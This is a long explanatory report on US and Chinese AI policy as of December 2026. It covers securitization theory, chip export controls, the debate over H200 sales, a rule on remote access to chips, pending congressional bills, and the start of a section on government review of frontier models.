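# Security control or openness: the unsettled AI strategies of the United States and China

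## What securitization and openness mean in AI policy

The United States and China, the two leading powers in artificial intelligence, each see the technology as both a security asset and a commercial product. Advanced AI helps armies, intelligence services and weapon designers, which is a reason to guard it. But the country whose AI spreads furthest earns revenue and gains more influence over technical standards, which is a reason to sell it widely or even give it away. As of December 2026, neither government has settled on one of these views.

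American companies build the most capable AI models, called frontier models, and the American firm Nvidia designs the leading chips for training and running them. Chinese companies trail by some months and have less computing power, or compute. Many publish open-weight models, which means anyone may download a model's trained numerical settings (its weights) and run or modify it on their own machines. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China. China objected to those restrictions for years, and in October 2026 it published its own draft export controls on AI models.

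Commentators in both countries describe the choice as one between securitization and openness. They use both words loosely, although "securitization" has a fairly exact meaning.

### Securitization

The term "securitization" comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of international-relations scholars. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the standard account in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Older security studies mostly took threats as given and measured them, for instance by counting missiles. Buzan and colleagues asked how an issue comes to count as a security matter. Someone with authority, usually a state leader or official, declares that something endangers the survival of a thing people value, most often the state itself. An audience accepts or rejects this declaration, which is only a "securitizing move" until it is accepted. If the audience accepts it,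 the government can take steps that ordinary politics would not allow, such as bans and secrecy. The three scholars compared the declaration to acts such as betting or naming a ship, in a passage that appears in E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, stress that calling an issue securitized means only that someone has persuasively portrayed it as a threat to survival. The danger may or may not be real, so one can believe both that Washington has securitized AI chips and that it was right to do so.

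In politics, "securitization" is usually a complaint. Xiao (2026), in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, warned from Tsinghua University in Beijing that "excessive securitisation" would split the world's technology into rival blocs. Xiao's example was distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Xiao wrote that engineers routinely use it to make models cheaper, and that American policymakers had turned a question of optimisation into one of national security. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives the same month that Chinese laboratories had run large distillation campaigns against American models and that the United States should prevent them, though he added that they do not fully explain China's progress. The two accounts are compatible, because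 distillation can be an ordinary technique, a source of real losses for American firms and a securitized issue at the same time.

Officials can also talk about danger without securitizing in the full 1998 sense. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded the vocabulary of 25 American texts from government bodies, technical organizations and news outlets, and separated a threat style from a risk style. Writers using the threat style name an enemy and demand exceptional action, while those using the risk style describe diffuse future harms and ask for precaution through fairly normal regulation. The 2019 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, mentions China 696 times. Militarization accounts for 10.67% of its coded passages and regulation for 3.34%. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, militarization accounts for 1.60%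 and regulation for 20.32%.

Those figures measure how officials talk, which can be a poor guide to what they do. The administration that issued the mild 2023 order also imposed the 2022 and 2023 chip controls, which, according to Chan, shocked the Chinese party-state.

In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, Zeng (2021) argued that the central government securitizes AI to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Old anxieties about technological backwardness and the safety of the regime make those audiences receptive. On this reading, security talk speeds up AI development in China, whereas a reader of American policy might expect it to lead to restrictions. Chan reports that China's latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through American-led export controls, a phrase very close to the one securitization theorists use.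 Zeng also thought such talk could make policy more inward-looking and techno-nationalist and damage the industry it was supposed to help.

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) mapped which terms occur near each other in official texts from 2023 to 2025. *Anquan* was the best-connected term in the Chinese network, and its closest neighbour was "stability". In the American texts, "risk" was the central term, and the nearest neighbours of "safety" were the engineering terms "robustness" and "reliability". American and Chinese officials who agree that AI must be "safe" may therefore mean quite different things. The finding bears more on domestic regulation than on export licences, because the examples the paper gives of its material are general governance documents, such as Biden's order and China's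 Global AI Governance Initiative.

Each country's alarm also feeds the other's. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to feel safer make its rival feel less safe. Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, describes a recent example. After the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, the chatbot's success made Beijing fear for its technological position and its ideological control, so it regulated generative AI while promoting its own firms. The Chinese company DeepSeek then had its own technical success, which made Washington anxious in turn.

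### Openness, layer by layer

Openness here means letting AI chips, models, services or research cross borders with few restrictions. A single scale of openness can't describe a whole country, because its government may treat each layer of AI differently.

The lowest layer is chipmaking equipment, above all the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. The next layer is the chips themselves. A company that cannot import chips may still rent time on them in a foreign data centre (remote access). The developer of a finished model can release the weights, or keep them on its own servers and let customers send requests over the internet (API access). Engineers who move between countries and money that funds foreign laboratories affect every layer.

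How easily a government can reverse a decision to share AI technology depends on the layer of the AI stack. It can order a company to cut off an API customer or a data-centre tenant within days. It cannot recall an exported chip, although the chip wears out and newer ones overtake it. Released weights are the hardest to take back, since thousands of people may hold copies and no authority can recall them. Releasing weights is therefore a more lasting commitment for a country than selling access.

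### How an export control works

Under American export controls, a company that wants to send a listed item to a restricted destination must apply for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department. The outcome depends heavily on the standard of review. BIS will very probably refuse an application under a "presumption of denial", while the outcome of a case-by-case review is open. In *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026), a note to clients, the law firm Willkie expected BIS to approve at least some applications under case-by-case review, depending on the exporter, the customer and the bureau's view of national security.

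A government can therefore loosen or tighten trade without changing the list of controlled items. On 13 January 2026, for example, BIS announced a rule that moved Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips to case-by-case review for China, provided that exporters meet certain security requirements (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026).

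Other controls depend on who the customer is. The Entity List names foreign companies, research institutes, government bodies and individuals that BIS reasonably believes are involved, or at significant risk of becoming involved, in activities against American security or foreign policy interests. Anyone who sells them the items specified in their entry needs a licence. Controls can also depend on who owns the buyer. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, summarised guidance that requires a licence to export advanced chips to any buyer whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the buyer itself is.

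According to BIS's *What is a deemed export*, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, even though nothing is shipped. If a Chinese engineer on a work visa in California opens a controlled design file, the law treats the employer as having exported it to China. The rule does not apply to citizens, permanent residents or people with protected status. It also exempts fundamental research, meaning work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, which includes a good deal of academic AI.

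The quickest instrument is the "is-informed" letter. BIS privately warns a single company of an unacceptable risk that its goods will reach the wrong users, and the company then needs a licence for the transactions the letter describes, without prior public rulemaking. Miller & Chevalier's *Key Takeaways from New BIS Restrictions on AI Chips to China* (2025) observed that the bureau was increasingly using such letters. Of all these tools, the letter comes closest to what securitization theory calls an exceptional measure. The ordinary licence system, with its published lists and criteria, looks more like risk management.

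China has its own system of export controls, which the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) administers.

### Where the two countries stand

The table gives each country's position on each layer in early December 2026. The American entries concern what Washington allows out of the country, especially to China. Several of the Chinese entries reflect what companies do with Beijing's tolerance or support.

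| Layer | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | Closed to China at the advanced end | Building its own |
| Chips | Case by case below the top line | Pushing domestic substitutes |
| Remote access | Licence rule since November | Cloud firms expanding abroad |
| Model weights | Official support, under challenge | Open in practice, controls in draft |
| API access | Promoted abroad, in dispute since a June directive | Sold abroad by cloud firms |
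| Talent and investment | Deemed-export licences, investment screening | State-steered capital, published research |

The United States and China each have a policy on every layer, although observers who call the two governments undecided sometimes suggest that they have none. Neither government's policies add up to one stance, and some have changed direction within months.

American chip policy shows this best. Nvidia designed its H20 chip for the Chinese market, to comply with the limits then in force. In April 2025 BIS sent Nvidia is-informed letters requiring a licence to export it, and did the same to its rival AMD. The lawyers at Miller & Chevalier took this as a sign that a broader tightening was coming, which was reasonable at the time. Nvidia reported $2.5 billion of H20 chips that it could not ship, according to Mondaq's *Chipmakers Confirm New US Export Licensing Approach Consistent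 With US-China Framework Agreement*. By July the bureau appeared willing to grant licences again. In December President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200, a more powerful chip. The January rule on licensing those sales came nine months after the H20 restriction. Congress is now weighing bills that would tighten the rules again.

Policy on overseas sales shifted in a similar way, with less publicity. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. That left a gap for Chinese-owned companies outside China, which BIS did not close until it issued guidance on 31 May 2026. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported one supply-chain source's estimate that hundreds of thousands of chips had passed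 through the gap in the meantime. An Nvidia official replied that the guidance changed nothing for the company, because the Commerce Department had already imposed the licence requirement on it by letter. The two statements are hard to reconcile because Nvidia holds so much of the market, and outsiders have little chance of checking them because such letters are private.

The American position on model weights has changed at least twice. The AI Diffusion Rule contained a worldwide licence requirement for the weights of closed models, according to a summary on JD Supra, but that requirement ended with the rest of the rule. The Trump administration then declared its support for open models. American officials and companies have since been arguing over whether developers should be free to publish the weights of their most advanced models. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America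 Needs a New Theory* responds to this dispute.

China has mostly run two policies side by side rather than reversing course. In April 2026, Chan described Chinese firms as using open releases to win users around the world while the state pursued self-sufficiency in nearly every part of the chip supply chain. Six months later, MOFCOM's draft raised the possibility of export controls on the kind of model those firms give away.

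The Trump administration combined its aims in one document in July 2025, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan called for the federal government to create "a supportive environment for open models", which it described as having geostrategic value, but left the decision to release a model with its developer. It also called for exporting the American "full stack" (hardware, models, software, applications and standards) to every country willing to join an American AI alliance, so that allies would not turn to rivals. It proposed stricter enforcement of chip export controls, with location checks built into the hardware, more monitoring of buyers abroad, and new controls on the components of chipmaking machines. Allies that replaced restricted American exports with their own could face secondary tariffs.

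Most of this is consistent if the United States supplies the stack to friends and denies it to adversaries, but that division is hard to maintain in practice. Miller & Chevalier expected BIS to look more closely at shipments to Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates because chips sold there might end up in China, and selling more hardware to partners leaves more to monitor. The plan's location checks are an attempt to address this. Open weights are harder to control because anyone in Shenzhen can download an open American model as easily as anyone in Seoul, and no licence condition can make it available to one but not the other.

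## The American argument over selling AI chips to China

Almost nobody in Washington wants to sell China the best American chips. Bloomberg reporter Maggie Eastland notes that President Trump has repeatedly supported keeping Nvidia's Blackwell processors, and the newer Vera Rubin line, away from Chinese buyers. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary and the cabinet's leading advocate of sales, would also hold back the top products. The two camps disagree about the next most advanced chips, above all the H200, from the generation before Blackwell.

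The January 2026 rule on the H200 allows sales to China under conditions published in the Federal Register. An exporter may send China and Macau at most half as many units of a product as it ships to customers for use in the United States. Chinese orders must not divert factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. The buyer in China must screen its remote users to keep out blacklisted companies. The administration also claimed a quarter of the revenue, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Opponents of the sales think no conditions can make them safe, while supporters think the rule's limits are roughly right.

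### The case for denial

People who want to withhold the chips begin their case with Chinese laboratories' shortage of computing power. *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), from the hawkish advocacy group FDD Action, collects statements by Chinese technology founders who describe computing power, rather than money or engineers, as the main constraint on their work. Lin Junyang, one of Alibaba's AI leads, told a conference in Beijing that American compute might be "one to two orders of magnitude larger than ours", or ten to a hundred times larger. Chinese executives may have reasons to emphasise a shortage, such as attracting state support, but they have been saying this for some time and their behaviour fits it. DeepSeek, for instance, relied on older Nvidia chips or capacity rented abroad for its flagship models.

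A training run needs a roughly fixed amount of calculation, so a laboratory with a fifth of its rival's computing power must run its chips five times as long or settle for a smaller model. Laboratories also need chips to serve the finished model to customers and to run the experiments that lead to the next one. A shortage therefore slows a laboratory at every stage, and talent cannot fully make up for it.

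Withholding American chips would achieve little if Chinese factories could replace them. Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on AI policy and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that they cannot. By his estimate, which FDD Action cites, the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as the best from Huawei, China's leading chip designer, and will be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. Huawei's chips also have slower memory, weaker links between chips and less mature software, so five of them cannot match one of Nvidia's. McGuire calculated that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

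Shipping three million H200s to China is a distant scenario. Under the January rule's cap, Nvidia could ship that many only if it also sold six million in the United States, and actual shipments have been tiny. McGuire's projections also depend on how quickly Chinese factories improve, which outsiders can only estimate. Still, the calculation explains why his side cares about older chips. The H200 is far from Nvidia's best chip, but Chinese laboratories have to compare it with what they can get in quantity from Huawei.

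Gregory Allen, who worked on military AI at the Defense Department and founded the analysis firm Decision Tree Research, attributes China's difficulty to American restrictions on chipmaking tools. In NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026), Allen says both governments regard the technology as "foundational to the future of military superiority". He also says billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's advanced chips have reached China anyway, some going to military research organisations.

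According to Croucher (2026), in *Why Nvidia is a war over "America First"*, the case for denial is that tighter controls only have to give the United States more time as the leader and raise the cost of catching up. No serious advocate claims that they will stop Chinese AI for good. A lead of a year or so matters a lot to people who expect AI to change warfare and espionage. On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency and several large technology companies urged organisations to upgrade their encryption, because advances in AI had put existing systems at risk. The first country to develop such a capability has some time to repair its own systems, and to break into others', before its rival catches up.

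Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is the leading holder of this view in the cabinet. He told CNBC that his department, the State and Defense Departments and the office of the US Trade Representative had all wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore company that authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. That puts Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer on his side, at least on enforcement, but it is weaker evidence of their individual views on licensed sales of the H200.

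In Congress, the case for controls has backers in both parties, who support it for different reasons. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026), Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, argues that Congress should review chip sales as it has reviewed major foreign arms sales since 1976. He calls the would-be buyers Alibaba and Tencent "Chinese military companies". John Moolenaar, a Republican who chairs the House committee on China, stresses smuggling, while Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, speaks of an arms race.

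Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, has an economic objection as well. She said that after the United States exports its technology, "China uses it, copies it, and puts us out of business" (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act*, 2026). Her argument would hold even if the chips had no military use. It also contradicts the commercial case for selling, since she expects the sales to turn Chinese customers into competitors.

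Anthropic has been the most outspoken of the AI laboratories. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the World Economic Forum in January that shipping chips like the H200 would be a big mistake, "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to the news report *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China*. The comparison overstates the danger, because a nuclear weapon has one use and most AI chips are used for ordinary commercial work. Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories that would buy the chips, and Nvidia profits from selling them, so neither company is neutral.

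### The case for selling

In the best-known argument for selling chips to China, Lutnick said in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough that its developers "get addicted to the American technology stack", while keeping the best chips at home. Chinese officials reportedly found the remark insulting, but it describes a coherent strategy. A Chinese laboratory that buys Nvidia hardware pays an American company. Its engineers learn Nvidia's software tools and write their code for them, so switching suppliers means rewriting that code and retraining the staff. Each purchase makes the next more likely, and Washington gains something it can threaten to take away.

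Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, makes the same argument. In May 2025 he called export controls "a failure" and said they had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from almost 95% to 50% as local rivals moved in. In a podcast interview in April 2026 he added that China already has abundant energy and can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. On this view, the United States cannot deny China compute and can only decide whose chips China uses.

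Huang's most effective argument is that banning Nvidia sales to China gives Huawei a large home market with no foreign competitor. Chinese orders pay for bigger production runs and better designs, and Huawei can then sell the improved chips abroad. Huang repeated this argument to Congress on 1 December 2026, the day he conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. The Business Times mostly described a victory for the hawks, but judged that this argument had survived the scandal.

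Ron Wright, co-founder of a coalition of AI businesses, extended the point to the rest of the world in *America won't win the AI race by ceding markets* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He wrote that Chinese cloud companies have committed roughly $84 billion to AI infrastructure through 2027 and offer foreign customers hardware, cloud services and software in one cheap package. Once a government has bought such a package and local developers have built on it, he argued, American companies will struggle to win them back. He added that American chip companies fund research from worldwide sales, so losing a large market weakens the next generation of American chips.

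Wright blames the 2022 controls for China's drive towards self-sufficiency. That is partly right, but Beijing set up a national chip fund in 2014 and had made domestic chips a goal of its industrial policy well before Washington restricted Nvidia. The controls can at most have sped up that policy. They may have sped it up considerably, because they gave Chinese companies a commercial reason to buy domestic chips that officials had previously had to push on them.

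Researchers and consultants outside the industry make broader versions of the case. Trump's former national security adviser Robert O'Brien co-founded the consultancy American Global Strategies, whose paper *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China* contends that controls on general-purpose AI technology "may already have outlived their usefulness". It argues that as Chinese substitutes improve, each control hurts China less and American companies more. The consultancy would keep controls only for narrow chokepoints and let the president adjust them.

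In *America's AI Debate Keeps Returning to the Same Key Question*, written at the conservative Hudson Institute, Hsu (2026) accepts targeted controls on the most advanced technology but thinks chips get too much attention in the debate. Developers choose models that are cheap and easy to modify. If the best of those models run well on Huawei's chips, as some variants of DeepSeek's V4 now do, Huawei gains customers whether or not its chips are the fastest. Hsu therefore wants more American open models that run best on American hardware, but does not directly discuss H200 sales.

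In press coverage of the dispute, David Sacks, a Trump adviser and an ally of the sellers, has mostly attacked his opponents' motives. In January he replied "Correct" to a social-media post that said Amodei had hired former Biden staff to push the issue. Even if true, that has no bearing on whether the sales are wise.

### The same logic in third countries

The American AI Exports Program applies the sellers' reasoning to countries that are not adversaries. Trump created it by executive order in July 2025, on the day the White House published its AI action plan. The plan called for full-stack exports, so the order told the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose complete packages, naming the countries they want to sell to and the federal help they need. The government can then back the chosen packages with loans, guarantees and other export finance.

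The aim, like the one Lutnick described for China, is to make foreign developers build on American technology before they build on anyone else's. American Global Strategies sees a need to hurry because it predicts that within a few years Beijing could offer developing countries a competitive stack and tie them to Chinese technical standards. A ministry that already runs its services on American chips and models would have less reason to accept Beijing's offer.

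Advocates of denial mostly agree with this. The AI OVERWATCH Act, their main bill, would also speed up trusted American companies' exports to allies and partners. According to Banks's office, the bill would give allies the best AI while leaving ownership, oversight and "strategic leverage" with the United States. So both camps believe exports can create useful dependence. They disagree about whether this would work on China, which is richer and more determined to escape dependence than almost any other customer.

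### Whether Washington can control the dependence

Huang's claim that China has enough chips is hard to reconcile with his claim that selling it more would make it reliant on American ones. If Chinese laboratories can get by with large numbers of weaker domestic chips, they can do without Nvidia whenever they choose, and Washington gains little leverage by selling. Opponents of sales face a similar problem, because if Chinese chips are as poor and scarce as McGuire says, Chinese laboratories would depend heavily on American ones, which is what Lutnick wants.

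McGuire's side can answer that leverage applies only to future deliveries, since Washington cannot recall chips already delivered, and a customer who stocks up before a cut-off loses little. Lutnick's side can reply that a laboratory near the frontier needs new hardware every couple of years, so the threat to stop deliveries still has some force. How much force it has depends on how fast Huawei improves in the meantime, which nobody outside China knows with much confidence.

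The argument that sales to China fund research has limits. FDD Action says American demand for advanced chips is very high and American companies should not have to wait behind Chinese ones. If Nvidia can sell every chip its suppliers can make, a Chinese order mostly replaces another order and adds little to the research budget. The argument is stronger for older or purpose-built chips that American customers do not want. Eastland reports that Nvidia made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the Chinese region in the three months to October. But the company has told investors to expect no revenue from China, so its plans do not depend on that money.

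The denial camp's best reply on Huawei is that Beijing itself protects the company's home market. Chinese regulators discouraged purchases of the H20 after Lutnick's remark, and Nvidia told investors that they had also restricted purchases of the H200. If Beijing decides how many American chips Chinese companies may buy, an American licence cannot keep Huawei's market open to competition. Supporters of sales can answer that steady American supply would make such restrictions harder to impose, because Chinese companies would lobby to keep buying. That is a fair point about incentives, but years of on-and-off American policy have given Chinese buyers good reason to distrust any promise of steady supply.

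The two camps also disagree about smuggling. McGuire sees it as a massive failure of compliance that better enforcement could fix. Supporters of engagement, in The Business Times's summary, conclude that the cases prove controls can be evaded but do not show that tighter ones would work. They might add that a company which buys legally at least deals with a known seller. The denial camp answers that even imperfect controls raise prices and limit volume. Smugglers can supply some laboratories, but they will struggle to equip a large data centre in China with identical, well-maintained hardware.

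Croucher writes in Newsweek, "Addiction is leverage only if the dealer really controls the supply." To control the supply, Washington would have to know where its chips are and who is using them, and be able to stop deliveries whenever it chose. It would also have to do this before China built a substitute. When chips reach Chinese users through a middleman in Singapore, the United States gives up computing power without gaining leverage over the buyer. Lutnick's strategy therefore needs strict enforcement nearly as much as Bessent's does, and tracking chips abroad ought to appeal to both of them.

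Cutting off a data-centre customer is easier than recalling an exported chip, so a policy designed purely to keep China dependent might steer Chinese laboratories towards American-controlled data centres. Washington has instead steered them away, partly because many of the data centres that served them belonged to foreign companies it did not control or trust.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

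Until recently a Chinese company could rent chips that it could not legally buy. In October 2023 BIS tightened its rules to bar exports of advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China, but the wording did not clearly cover a data centre in Malaysia that bought the chips itself and sold computing time to Chinese customers. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ten importers of advanced American AI chips, and concludes that much of the demand was Chinese.

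On 16 November 2026 BIS filed an interim final rule to close the gap, and it took effect three days later. An interim final rule binds companies before the public comments on it, and the comment period for this one runs until 19 January 2027. BIS announced, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the bureau to issue it.

The main control requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives certain foreign companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or any of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)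 cites a calculation by the news site TechCrunch that the threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.

That is a small cluster by the standards of AI training. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips of a similar class, and frontier laboratories now use far more. The Trump administration's rule is stricter on this point than the Biden administration's abandoned AI Diffusion Rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Biden rule would have let companies export more than twice as much computing power without a licence, as a low-volume order.

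A Japanese data-centre company that rents 500 H200s to a Chinese firm stays below the threshold. If it rents out 800, its supplier needs a licence to send the chips. The supplier still needs a licence if the 800 are split evenly between two buildings that share work as one system, because BIS adds up "linked data centers". The same is true if they are split between several Chinese customers, because the rule counts all their access together.

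The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. If the Japanese company bought its chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese customer above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs its approval. Data centres that already provide Chinese companies with significant computing power have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a licence to continue. American-owned data centres are not exempt.

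Exporters must do much of the work. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that they cannot use the usual exemption for foreign products with little American content. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that an exporter must obtain information about how the data centre checks its own customers, including whether anyone in a listed country controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use. The control also applies when a customer outside China uses the chips to train a model for a Chinese company, so an exporter may have to ask what its customer's customers are doing.

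Under an exception to the rule, a data centre may serve Chinese companies above the threshold if they use the chips only for "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks products or videos for users, and the exporter reports the arrangement. The exception excludes any system that generates new content, so an online retailer from Shenzhen can keep renting American chips in Singapore to recommend shoes, but not to train a chatbot.

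A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. Buyers with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Holland & Knight lists a further requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved parties.

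This makes the exports program harder to promote in those countries. A Malaysian company now has to wait for a licence to build its own data centre with American chips, while an American company building one in Malaysia does not. Malaysia may still get access to American AI, but more of it will come through American-owned data centres. Some governments will accept that, but others may consider Huawei as a result, which the program is meant to prevent.

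The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS previously advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it authority over cloud computing, but Congress did not pass it. WilmerHale's lawyers doubt that the bureau has the power to impose every part of the rule without such a law. BIS maintains that its 2023 wording already covered a Chinese company that paid for the chips or used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It has invited companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. Many had relied on the older advice, and some may go to court before they report any violations.

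In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) welcomed the rule and described it as closing a major loophole. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese shell companies to have AI chips made at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC or at Samsung. But McGuire pointed to another loophole that remains, because American controls still do not stop companies from selling advanced chips to Chinese-owned firms inside the United States, such as Aivres, the American affiliate of the blacklisted server maker Inspur.

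### Three bills in the defence package

A later administration could withdraw the November rule as easily as this one dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. Advocates of denial therefore want Congress to write the main restrictions into law, and have focused on three bills. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved versions of all three in the first four months of 2026. American Global Strategies instead wants the president to control the restrictions, so that policy can change with circumstances.

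| Bill | What it would do | Approved by the House committee |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; add congressional oversight of lesser chips | 21 January 2026 |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | 26 March 2026 |
| MATCH Act | Bar sales to China of key chipmaking machines; press allies to adopt the same limits | 22 April 2026 |

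Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025, days after Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) reported that the draft covered every chip at least as capable as Nvidia's H20. The Senate version, led by Banks and Warren, appeared on 30 April 2026. As introduced, it required the Commerce Department to certify that a sale would neither help foreign militaries or intelligence services nor leave American customers short of chips. Commerce would then notify Congress at least 30 days before approving the licence. According to Eastland, the current bill also contains provisions against remote access by Chinese AI firms, which would give part of the November rule a firmer legal basis.

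Trump already supports the ban on Blackwell-class chips, so its effect would be to remove his discretion, and his successor's, for 18 months. The H200 would remain legal to sell under licence. How much the bill restricted those sales would depend on the certifications, which the Commerce Department would make itself, and on how willing Congress was to object within a month.

The Chip Security Act deals with chips that leave the United States legally and then disappear. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in May 2025, and the committee approved it by 42 votes to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Earlier versions also obliged chipmakers to report suspected diversion. Nvidia and other companies had objected through an industry group that tracking was untested and might be technically infeasible.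 On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require specialised cloud companies outside the United States to run software that can report the location of its processors for government audits. The announcement weakens Nvidia's earlier objection, though a determined smuggler may still defeat the software.

The MATCH Act would restrict China's access to the machines it needs to make its own chips. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* describes a ban that covers every buyer in China, so a chipmaker could not avoid it by setting up a new subsidiary. The ban applies to deep ultraviolet immersion lithography machines, the most advanced that China can still buy, which come mainly from the Dutch company ASML. Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent limits, after which the United States would extend its own rules to foreign companies whose products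 rely on American technology.

Negotiators have softened parts of the bill. An amendment removed cryogenic etching tools, which carve fine channels into silicon, from the list of machines under a general ban. The original text would also have stopped foreign companies from servicing restricted machines already in Chinese factories, but the companies will instead need American permission. This matters because lithography machines need regular maintenance. The Dutch company ASML expects about a fifth of its revenue this year to come from China, so the Dutch government has a strong interest in how Washington decides whether to grant permission.

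As of 5 December 2026, none of the three bills was law. House and Senate leaders had approved adding them to the final version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy law, and Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last necessary approval on 3 December, according to Eastland's unnamed sources. Congress had not yet released the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it. Leaders could still drop a provision at this stage, as they did in 2025 with Banks's GAIN AI Act, which would have let American companies buy AI chips before Chinese ones could.

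The odds look much better this year. Congress has passed a defence authorisation every year for more than half a century, and Trump wants the military spending that comes with it. Marketplace published *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) before news of Scott's approval. In it, Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said Trump will have to sign almost anything in the bill, and Brendan Steinhauser of the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass as high as 65%. McGuire wrote on 5 December that all three were likely to pass by the end of the year.

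If they do, the Commerce Department will decide how chips must report their location and which repairs ASML may carry out in China. Members of both parties think the department's export bureau has too few experts, and Lutnick, who runs the department, favours selling chips to China.

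## The American argument over who may use frontier models

For eighteen days in June 2026, the Commerce Department kept a finished AI model under the kind of control it had until then used mostly on chips. Three days after Anthropic released the model, Claude Fable 5, to the public, the department demanded a licence for every foreigner who used it, anywhere in the world. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. Washington has argued since then over who should decide when a powerful model may be released, and to whom.

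### From a voluntary review to a worldwide shutdown

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company thought it too dangerous for general release and gave it to a few dozen security vendors, large technology companies and government testers under a programme called Project Glasswing. The law firm HSF Kramer writes that Mythos reportedly found flaws in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades.

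The White House drafted an executive order in response. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Trump rejected the order hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI czar, raised concerns. On 2 June he signed a weaker version, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026).

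Under Trump's order, the National Security Agency (NSA) leads classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and its director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before giving the model to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. Developers take part voluntarily, and the order states that nothing in this part authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Agencies had 60 days to design the scheme, so it did not yet exist when Anthropic released its next models a week after the order.

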